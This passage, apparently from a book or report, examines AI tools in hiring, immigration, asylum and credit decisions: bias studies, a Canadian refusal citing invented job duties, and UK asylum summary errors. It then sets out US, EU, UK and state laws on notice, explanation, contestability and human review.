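When the AI's recommendations were equal or moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from them. They resisted only the most extreme bias, and only slightly. The press article *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) takes this as a sign that people may recognise the bias, but not strongly enough to cancel it.

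Because the four qualified applicants were about equally good, a participant with four minutes could reasonably use the AI's recommendation to break a tie. Each participant also saw each level of bias only once and had little chance to notice a pattern. The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept an obviously wrong recommendation. The results are good evidence that reviewers pass on an AI's bias between similar applicants, but weaker evidence that they overlook factual mistakes.

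Participants were sometimes inattentive even without bad advice. The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 decisions, or 15%, because the participant had chosen the unqualified applicant. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, so professional recruiters might do better, although experience made no detectable difference within the study.

Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link a racial group with high or low status. They chose applicants who went against the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, though none of the direct comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant. The shift didn't detectably depend on what the AI recommended, so the test may have changed which applicants people preferred without making them less reliant on the AI.

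Distrusting the AI didn't fully protect participants from its influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for high-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. Reviewers who say a tool didn't influence them may therefore be wrong.

### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. According to the refusal letter, her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The letter described her duties as wiring control circuits, building "control and robot panels", programming and troubleshooting. As the Canadian lawyer Deidre Powell (2026) recounts in *When AI gets it wrong*, Adé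 had never done that work or mentioned it in her application.

A disclaimer in the letter stated that generative AI had helped process her application, that an officer had verified all generated content, and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted by haroldbasset in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal. In November 2024, the department had told Parliament that it used no external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024).

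Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, thought the AI had hallucinated her job description. He couldn't understand how a person had approved it, and said, "I would love to see what the officer saw." The department replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026).

A wrong job code is another possible explanation. Canada classifies jobs by code, and each code has its own list of typical duties, so if someone entered the wrong code, the letter may have compared Adé with the wrong occupation. Moving2Canada, a website for immigrants, states that the refusal used a completely different code from the one in her application, though it relied on the Star's report and acknowledged that it might be missing information. Another applicant's documents could also have ended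 up in her file or in the prompt.

A mix-up seems more likely than pure invention. When a model invents details, they usually fit the surrounding text, so a model summarising an immunologist's file would be more likely to make up laboratory work than robot panels. The duties in the letter are also consistent with one real job. But both explanations could be true, since a model given the wrong code or document could have written a fluent paragraph from it. The department's records could settle the question if they include the documents the model received, the text it produced and the officer's notes.

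The remedy depends on the cause of the error. A newer model would be less likely to invent a job, but if it received only the wrong person's documents, it would probably still summarise them accurately. A model given the whole file might notice the conflict.

The officer's check failed under either explanation. Anyone who compared the letter with Adé's application would have noticed that she was a biomedical researcher. The disclaimer, as reported, stated that an officer had verified the generated content but not what the officer had compared it with. An officer who checked only whether the stated duties justified a refusal would have found no problem, because an electrical worker's duties don't match a scientist's.

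Even if AI produced the false duties, it could be literally true that it neither made nor recommended the decision. The refusal rested on those duties, so the model would have supplied the reason for refusal without recommending anything. If an officer introduced the error instead, the department may be right that AI was irrelevant.

The department reopened the file after Vukelic asked it to reconsider, which at least postponed any need to go to court. Powell's April 2026 account doesn't cover what happened after that.

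People disagree about how much time officers have for such checks. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each application for temporary residence. Those figures don't cover permanent residence, so they can't explain Adé's refusal. But two minutes would not be enough to compare a generated summary with a long file. The department told the same publication that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. That rule is hard to apply if a tool can summarise a person's work history beforehand, because that history may determine the decision.

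### The UK's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested its summarisation tool before using it widely. The tool uses a language model to summarise applicants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024, in which caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and a comparison group logged 95 without it.

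On average, caseworkers with the tool took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. Technical specialists found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked information. About 6 of the 26 caseworkers (23%) who answered a survey after the first pilot were not fully confident in the summaries.

A sample of decisions showed similar quality with and without the tool, and the caseworkers interviewed didn't think the summaries had influenced them. But specialists had removed the 9% of summaries that were faulty before any caseworker saw them. This protected applicants, but it meant the pilot didn't test whether caseworkers would catch a faulty summary. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small and relied on self-reported data, and recommended fixing known limitations and monitoring accuracy during any wider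 rollout.

The summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. A caseworker who doubted a statement had to search the whole transcript, and some caseworkers reported saving little time as a result. A separate tool that searches the Home Office's information on applicants' home countries does provide references, and caseworkers must open the full document before relying on it.

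Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that all asylum caseworkers received the summarisation tool in April 2026. The group, which campaigns on digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, says they run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 56 summaries went to a second review and 30 failed again, equal to 15% of the original sample.

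Both figures are above the pilot's 9%, but the standards differ. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary for missing information alone. Under the later rules, a summary fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that specialists also score whether a summary omits the most important facts, but a low score on that doesn't fail it. The true rate of harmful omissions could therefore be higher than the failure rate. The figures also don't establish that the tool got worse.

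The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth estimates about 70,000 cases over the four months, from an average of 17,515 a month. If each had one summary and the sample was representative, then

70,000 × 0.15 = 10,500 summaries would have been faulty.

Caseworkers reported seven bad summaries to the official inbox in that time. Even if the tool had produced only a tenth as many summaries, about 1,050 would have been faulty. Some caseworkers probably noticed a mistake, used the transcript instead and didn't report it. But the inbox provides almost no evidence that staff are finding the errors, so the Home Office can't assume that they are.

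Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers could not use the tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Ministers have also said that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth thinks this conflicts with the reported saving of 23 minutes, which came from spending less time on the transcript. In his view, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

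A summary can help someone read a long transcript faster, or refresh the memory of a caseworker who has already read it. But a faster reader may concentrate on the facts in the summary and miss one that it omits. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group makes the related point that the tools create new text for the caseworker instead of only organising the existing evidence.

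A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o. Adding page references and checking more summaries would help with any model, but the Home Office would have to make both changes. The department told WIRED in October that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for information while choosing what to inspect next year.

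### When the defence holds

The claim that a human decides is strongest when the reviewer has few cases and can check specific facts. An analyst who receives one sanctions alert, with both records and the power to clear it, can compare the birth dates in a minute to check whether the model has confused two people.

Review is nominal when the person approving an answer has no realistic chance of finding it wrong, even if the decision carries an official signature. This applies to an officer who sees only the model's summary and to a recruiter who never opens the files below the cut-off.

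Most cases fall somewhere between, so an organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. In the opening example, the model gets 600 of 20,000 files wrong. Suppose reviewers correct 80% of those errors but also wrongly overturn 2% of the 19,400 correct answers:

Errors they miss: 600 × 0.20 = 120

Errors they add: 19,400 × 0.02 = 388

Total: 508

The review removes 480 errors but introduces 388 new ones, a net reduction of only 92. If reviewers overturned more than about 2.5% of the correct answers, they would add more errors than they removed. Telling them to be more sceptical could therefore increase errors unless they also have the records needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

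An organisation can estimate how often reviewers catch the model's errors, and how often they overturn its correct answers, by mixing files with known answers into their normal work. Some of these files should contain deliberate mistakes, and the organisation should intercept them all before they affect anyone. The rate at which reviewers overrule the model is easier to collect but harder to interpret. If the model is wrong about 3% of the time, reviewers who overrule nothing in 1,000 files have almost certainly missed errors, but reviewers who overrule 30 may have found the errors or overturned 30 correct answers.

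An organisation could also have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's. This should reduce the recommendation's influence, but Wilson and colleagues did not test it, since their participants saw the résumés and recommendations together. This approach also loses most of the time the model saves, so it may be practical only for refusals or for a random sample of files.

Wilson and colleagues don't recommend removing people from these decisions, because people can respond to unusual circumstances and take responsibility for the result. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not go far enough. A rule could also require the organisation to show how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

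## Notice and reasons for the person affected

Kémy Adé's lawyer could challenge her refusal because the letter listed the duties the department attributed to her. If the letter had said only that she didn't meet the requirements, nobody outside the department would have found out about the robot panels. The person affected often knows better than any reviewer whether the facts are right, but can correct them only after seeing them.

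### Three separate duties

An organisation may have to tell people that it uses AI, tell them that a decision went against them, or give them the actual reasons for it. These duties are easy to confuse. The programmer who applied for the backend job might read on the careers page that the employer uses AI to assess applications, and later get a rejection email. Neither would help the programmer much. If the employer gave a reason, such as "We found no evidence of SQL in your résumé", the programmer could point to the evidence on page two.

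The main laws in the United States and the European Union combine these duties in different ways.

| Law | AI use | Adverse decision | Actual reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | No | Yes | Yes, in the notice or on request |
| US consumer-report law, in hiring | No, but the employer must disclose that it will get a report | Yes | No, but the applicant gets a copy of the report |
| EU data protection law, fully automated decisions | Yes | No separate duty | Yes, on request |
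| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes, from December 2027 | No separate duty | Main elements of the decision, on request |
| California privacy regulations | Yes, by January 2027 | No separate duty | Explanation on request |
| Illinois employment law | Yes | No | No |

### Refusals of credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the requirements for the notice, which must be in writing and state the action taken, the lender's name and address, the applicant's rights under the Act and the federal agency responsible for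 the lender. The notice must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days, in which case the lender must reply within 30 days of receiving her request.

A lender doesn't have to call a refusal an "adverse action", according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the federal regulator's official interpretation of Regulation B. The lender also doesn't have to mention AI.

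A conversation can trigger the duty to give notice before anyone fills in a form. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender has refused an application if it evaluates someone's information, decides not to approve a loan and tells the person so. The CFPB's example is a lender who tells a consumer that it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. If a chatbot on the lender's website gave the same answer after evaluating the person's details, the lender would probably owe a notice.

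The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under the rule, quoted in the forum post *Reg B adverse action*, a lender can't give as a reason that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or that the applicant's credit score was too low. The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

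Accuracy is the hardest of these requirements for a chatbot to meet. An applicant may have high debts, but "high debts" is still a false reason if the model refused the loan because of something else.

Regulation B includes a sample form with common reasons that a lender can tick, but the closest one may not be specific enough. In an example from the regulation that Compliance Alliance reproduces, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's "insufficient credit references".

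A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers information from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau. Anyone who takes adverse action because of a consumer report, including an employer, must notify the person affected. The notice must name the agency and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

A lender that uses a credit report may have to satisfy both statutes. The CFPB pointed out in 2023 that listing the factors that lowered someone's credit score does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for refusing a loan. For example, if a short credit history lowered an applicant's score but the lender refused her because of her debts, the letter has to mention the debts.

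### The guidance that no longer stands

The CFPB had published three circulars applying these laws to complex models. In 2022, it rejected the argument that a lender could skip giving specific reasons because its algorithm was too complex to explain. In 2023, it warned lenders against relying on the sample form when the reasons listed on it were inaccurate. The 2024 circular concerned background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring.

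The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists all three as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. It also lists a 2021 opinion that warned agencies against matching records to people by name alone.

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) didn't change the statutes or Regulation B. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the CFPB withdrew 67 documents because of a general policy against issuing guidance, without questioning their content, and promised to consider reinstating some.

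An applicant can therefore no longer cite the circulars as the regulator's current position. She can still rely on the duty to give accurate and specific reasons under Regulation B and its official interpretation. Credit agencies still have a statutory duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, so she can also still have a claim if a consumer report lists a namesake's conviction as hers.

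### One refusal explained two ways

The simple scorecard from the discussion of credit risk shows how a lender can write a compliant reason. An applicant with both a late payment and high debts has an estimated risk of 25%, and the lender refuses anyone above 11.8%. Its letter could include:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan of $10,000. Our main reasons were:
>
> 1. You made a late loan payment in the past 12 months.
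> 2. Your debts are more than 40% of your income.

The letter would also contain the other items Regulation B requires and, if the late payment came from a credit bureau's report, the FCRA notice. The two reasons are specific, and they are accurate because those factors raised the score.

The lender can also calculate what would have changed the result.

| Change to the application | Estimated risk | Decision |
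|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | Refuse |
| No late payment | 13.0% | Refuse |
| Debts below 40% of income | 16.8% | Refuse |
| Both changes | 8.3% | Approve |

Regulation B doesn't require this table, but it would help the applicant. If she only pays down her debts and reapplies next month, the lender will refuse her again.

Now suppose another lender sends her file to a chatbot and instructs it to answer "approve" or "refuse", and the chatbot answers "refuse". Two weeks later, an employee pastes the file into a new conversation and asks why the lender refused her application. The chatbot replies, "Your income is insufficient for the amount of credit requested."

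The chatbot could only suggest a reason that fitted, even though that sentence looks like a proper one. The second conversation contained only the file and the outcome, with no record of what had produced the first answer. Asking in the original conversation would not solve this, because a model's stated reasons can differ from what influenced its estimate.

The lender could investigate by changing one detail at a time and running the original prompt again. Suppose it gets these results:

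| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, applicant is a bartender | 19 |
| Income raised by half | 18 |
| Occupation changed to office manager | 2 |

Occupation made a large difference and income made almost none, so the letter would give the wrong reason. The CFPB gave a very similar example in its 2023 circular, quoted in JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials*, in which a letter citing insufficient income would probably break the law if an algorithm had refused the person because of their profession. The circular is no longer in effect, but the same conclusion follows from the requirement to describe the factors actually considered.

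Loan officers also rationalise their decisions, but an officer can write down her reasons while she is deciding, and her manager can question her about them. The chatbot's explanation could also be right, but the lender would know that only after testing it, and the tests cover only the details that somebody thought to change. They also require the model version that made the decision, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

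It is safer to have the chatbot extract facts from the file, have software or a person check them, and let a scorecard or written rules decide. The reasons then come from the rules that the applicant failed. Switching to a newer chatbot would not achieve this if the lender still asked it for the reasons after the decision.

### Are hiring scores consumer reports?

Rejected job applicants in the United States usually have no right to be told why they were rejected. Plaintiffs suing Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to large employers, are seeking other protections for applicants under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA).

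Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed the suit on January 20, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reported. Their complaint, *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), states that Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a link that contained Eightfold's web address, but she did not get an interview.

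According to the complaint, Eightfold gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. A language model compares the applicant's profile with the job, other software adds features such as overlapping skills, and a final model turns these into a score. Eightfold trained that final model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, data that a general-purpose chatbot lacks. However, the suit doesn't depend on whether the scores are accurate.

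The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. The FCRA's definition of a consumer report covers information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, as well as debts, that an agency supplies for employment decisions. If the scores fit that definition, an employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will get a report, and must have their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a chance to dispute it.

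The National Law Review notes that the plaintiffs would not have to prove the software was biased. The FCRA provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of 100,000 applicants with one violation each could claim between $10 million and $100 million.

The case depends heavily on where Eightfold's data comes from. The complaint alleges that the company collects information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and keeps applicants' data to evaluate them and others for later jobs. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold replies that it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. The National Law Review raises another possible defence, an exemption for information that is only about a consumer's dealings with whoever makes the report.

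The plaintiffs also cite the CFPB's 2024 circular, which suggested that a vendor could qualify as an agency if it used data from other employers or public sources to produce scores. The CFPB withdrew the circular eight months before the lawsuit, so the court may give it little weight.

The case is now in federal court in Northern California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it in April 2026, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reported, and filed its reply brief in July. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

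A win for the plaintiffs might not help job applicants screened with an ordinary chatbot. If the employer writes its own prompt and supplies only the applicant's résumé, it is harder to argue that an outside company has compiled a report. Even where the FCRA applies, the applicant gets a copy of the report but not the employer's reasons, so she could correct a false job title but might never learn why she scored 2.5.

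### The €10 phone contract

EU law gives people a stronger right to an explanation when software makes the decision alone. In those cases, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. When CK sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this didn't explain her score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

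The Vienna court noticed that the explanation seemed to contradict the decision. The information the company gave CK, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the profiling had classed her as unable to pay even €10 a month. She could see the conflict because she knew she had been refused. If the company had sent her a false but unfavourable score, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

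An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges behind those values. To let CK check this information, the company would also have had to provide a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a different standard on February 27, 2025. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could also be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as the table of changes to the loan application does.

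A company also can't refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The judgment rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases.

Publishing a chatbot's prompt would probably fail this standard because, like a formula, the prompt wouldn't show an applicant which of her details mattered. The words "actually applied" also count against a rationale that the chatbot writes after the decision. A company could instead base its explanation on repeated runs with changed details, like those for the bartender, if it had kept the prompt and could still use the same model.

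This right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR usually also provides a right to human intervention in these decisions. The right to an explanation may still apply when a human reviewer is added. In a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

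Enforcement is slow. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the 2025 ruling, and the Vienna court still had to decide her case.

### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions made partly by a person. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment and credit assessment. Under Article 26(11), an organisation that uses a high-risk system listed there to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so.

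Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It could therefore help a job applicant who falls outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions because a recruiter approved the chatbot's recommendation.

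The EU postponed much of this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For Annex III systems, the amended *Article 113* delays the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Article 26 is in the third section, so organisations don't yet have to give the notice it requires.

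It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions listed in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 doesn't yet cover anything. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit assessment and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 explicitly.

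The bank's argument seems somewhat stronger because Article 86 itself refers to high-risk systems. Until a court decides, an applicant in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies.

### California and Illinois

California has two sets of rules for automated hiring decisions, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the rules employers face as increasingly complex. The state's Civil Rights Council regulations have applied anti-discrimination law to these tools since October 1, 2025, but they impose no general duty to notify applicants.

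California Privacy Protection Agency regulations require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to notify people before using technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions such as hiring and lending. They must explain the technology's purpose and how it works, and tell people about their rights to information and, with some exceptions, to opt out. A person can later request an explanation of the logic and of how the business used the output in their case. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

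A business can avoid these duties if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who never opens the files of applicants below the cut-off would not meet that test for those applicants.

Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, however much a human contributes to the decision. The clause mentions notice to "an employee", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers outside applicants. The state's Department of Human Rights must write rules on when and how employers give notice. Employers don't have to give reasons, so one could comply without telling the programmer that the model had found no evidence of SQL.

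## Contesting a decision and who answers for it

Suppose an employer does tell the programmer that the model found no evidence of SQL. The résumé mentions SQL on page two, but the software that extracted the text dropped that page. The programmer complains and attaches the same PDF. If the employer runs the file through the same system again, the software drops the same page and the model gives the same answer.

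### What a challenge requires

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can, in practice, challenge it and have it corrected. To do so, that person has to know that a decision was made, see the text the model received, get any mistakes in that text corrected, and reach someone with the authority to decide again.

Applicants can get stuck at any of these points. An employer that never replies to people below its cut-off gives them nothing to challenge. If the employer answers a request for "my data" with the uploaded PDF, which is complete, the applicant can't discover that a page was missing from the text the chatbot received. Correcting the employer's records may not change a score that the software has already stored. The employee who answers appeals may be able only to repeat the result.

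In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on draft rules in Colorado, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people invited to appeal a decision must also be able to identify its grounds and investigate what may be wrong. Thornhill also wants organisations to record what their reviewers actually considered.

The timing of a challenge also matters, because a lender can still approve a loan a month late, but an employer may have filled the job by then. An employer could avoid this by sending applicants the model's findings a few days before rejecting them. US law already requires something similar when an employer relies on a consumer report.

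### The records behind an appeal

Whoever handles the appeal has to reconstruct the decision, and each record answers a different question.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Original file | What the applicant submitted |
| Input as sent to the model | Whether the software lost a page or added someone else's text |
| Full prompt and settings | Which criteria the model received, and whether any were undefined |
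| Exact model version | Whether a rerun tests the same model |
| Raw output | What the model answered before software turned it into a status or a letter |
| Cut-off or rule | Why that answer led to a rejection |
| Reviewer's action | Whether a person opened the file, and what they changed |

The programmer would notice the missing page in about a minute by comparing the first two records. A customer check also needs a copy of the web pages and list entries that the software retrieved, because these change.

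An unlogged chatbot session leaves almost no record of how a decision was made. Suppose a recruiter pastes an applicant's two-page résumé into a chatbot on her own account, asks whether the applicant is suitable, enters "rejected" in the employer's system and deletes the conversation. The employer still has the résumé PDF and the recorded rejection, but it can't find out whether she pasted both pages, how she worded the question, which model answered, or whether earlier messages affected the answer. Asking the chatbot again may not reproduce the answer, as Microsoft found with the football match that Copilot invented.

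Even without a log, the employer can still treat this applicant fairly by having someone read the original résumé and make a new decision. But it needs a log to find the other applicants whose résumés lost a page in the same way.

Logs contain personal data, and European data protection law lets organisations keep such data only as long as they need it. An employer could delete each log soon after the deadline for appeals and lawsuits.

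### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

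Organisations can reply that their software only advises. The German credit bureau SCHUFA did so in the dispute that led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case at the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

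The court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Because the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank lent, producing it was itself an automated decision.

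The ruling also closed a gap in the right to an explanation. If the court had found that only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't have explained it because it didn't have the information. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

The law firm Bristows observes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that this extends Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. A chatbot's recommendation can be very similar to a score, depending on how the organisation uses it.

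| Arrangement | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone to whom the chatbot gives less than 70 | Yes, unless the effect is minor |
| A vendor's chatbot recommends refusal, and the bank almost always follows it | Probably, as with SCHUFA |
| The bank's own chatbot recommends refusal, and loan officers almost always follow it | Arguable |
| A chatbot summarises the file, and an officer decides from the summary | Doubtful |
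| An officer reads the whole file and often disagrees with the chatbot | Probably not |

It is arguable whether Article 22 covers the third arrangement, because the court was partly concerned with three-party cases. A bank that runs its own chatbot has both the file and the prompt, so the applicant knows whom to ask. But the court's main reason was that the score largely determined the outcome. That reason also applies within one organisation, since a bank could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the chatbot's output without reviewing it.

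The fourth is harder for an applicant. A summary contains no probability or recommendation, although an omission in it can determine the result.

A bank can partly measure how strongly its officers rely on a chatbot's recommendations. Suppose the chatbot recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and the officers refuse 985 of them. They may be following the chatbot, or they may read every file and agree because it is usually right. To find out, the bank could have officers decide a random sample of such files without seeing the recommendation. If they refused only 80% of the sample, the recommendation would account for roughly 185 of the 985 refusals.

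### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

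An organisation in the UK can now usually let software make a significant decision alone. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so an employer can't avoid them by having a recruiter approve every rejection without reading it. The Act doesn't define how much involvement is meaningful, but organisations must consider how far they used profiling to reach the decision. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

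Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. A solely automated decision based even partly on such data generally needs the person's explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis combined with a substantial public interest. These limits could be hard to comply with when a chatbot reads free text. A scorecard uses only the fields its designers chose, but a résumé may mention a union post or a long illness, and an employer may struggle to prove that these details did not affect the model's output.

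The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about these rules until May 29, 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered xAI's request for an injunction. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It will apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according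 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law covers more decisions than Article 22, because it can apply even when a person is involved. The system's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in a decision about matters such as employment, lending, housing or public benefits. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must describe the system's role and explain how to get more information, including the system's name, version and developer.

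The person can then have factual errors in their data corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", get a human review. The law requires the reviewer to be trained, to have information about the main factors behind the output, and to have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must not default to the system's answer and must consider the available primary evidence, so reading only the model's summary would not be enough.

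The right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. The programmer could ask the employer to restore the missing page, but not to change a score of 59. The finding "no evidence of SQL" is harder to classify, because it looks like a fact about the programmer but is also the model's evaluation of a text. The programmer can avoid arguing over which it is by asking for a human review.

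The law doesn't cover systems for money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance or fraud prevention, so it gives no right of appeal to a customer mistaken for a criminal with the same name. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review.

For at least three years, organisations must keep the records needed to prove they complied. The law mentions version identifiers and change logs as examples, but doesn't expressly require organisations to keep the prompt, the input as sent or the raw output.

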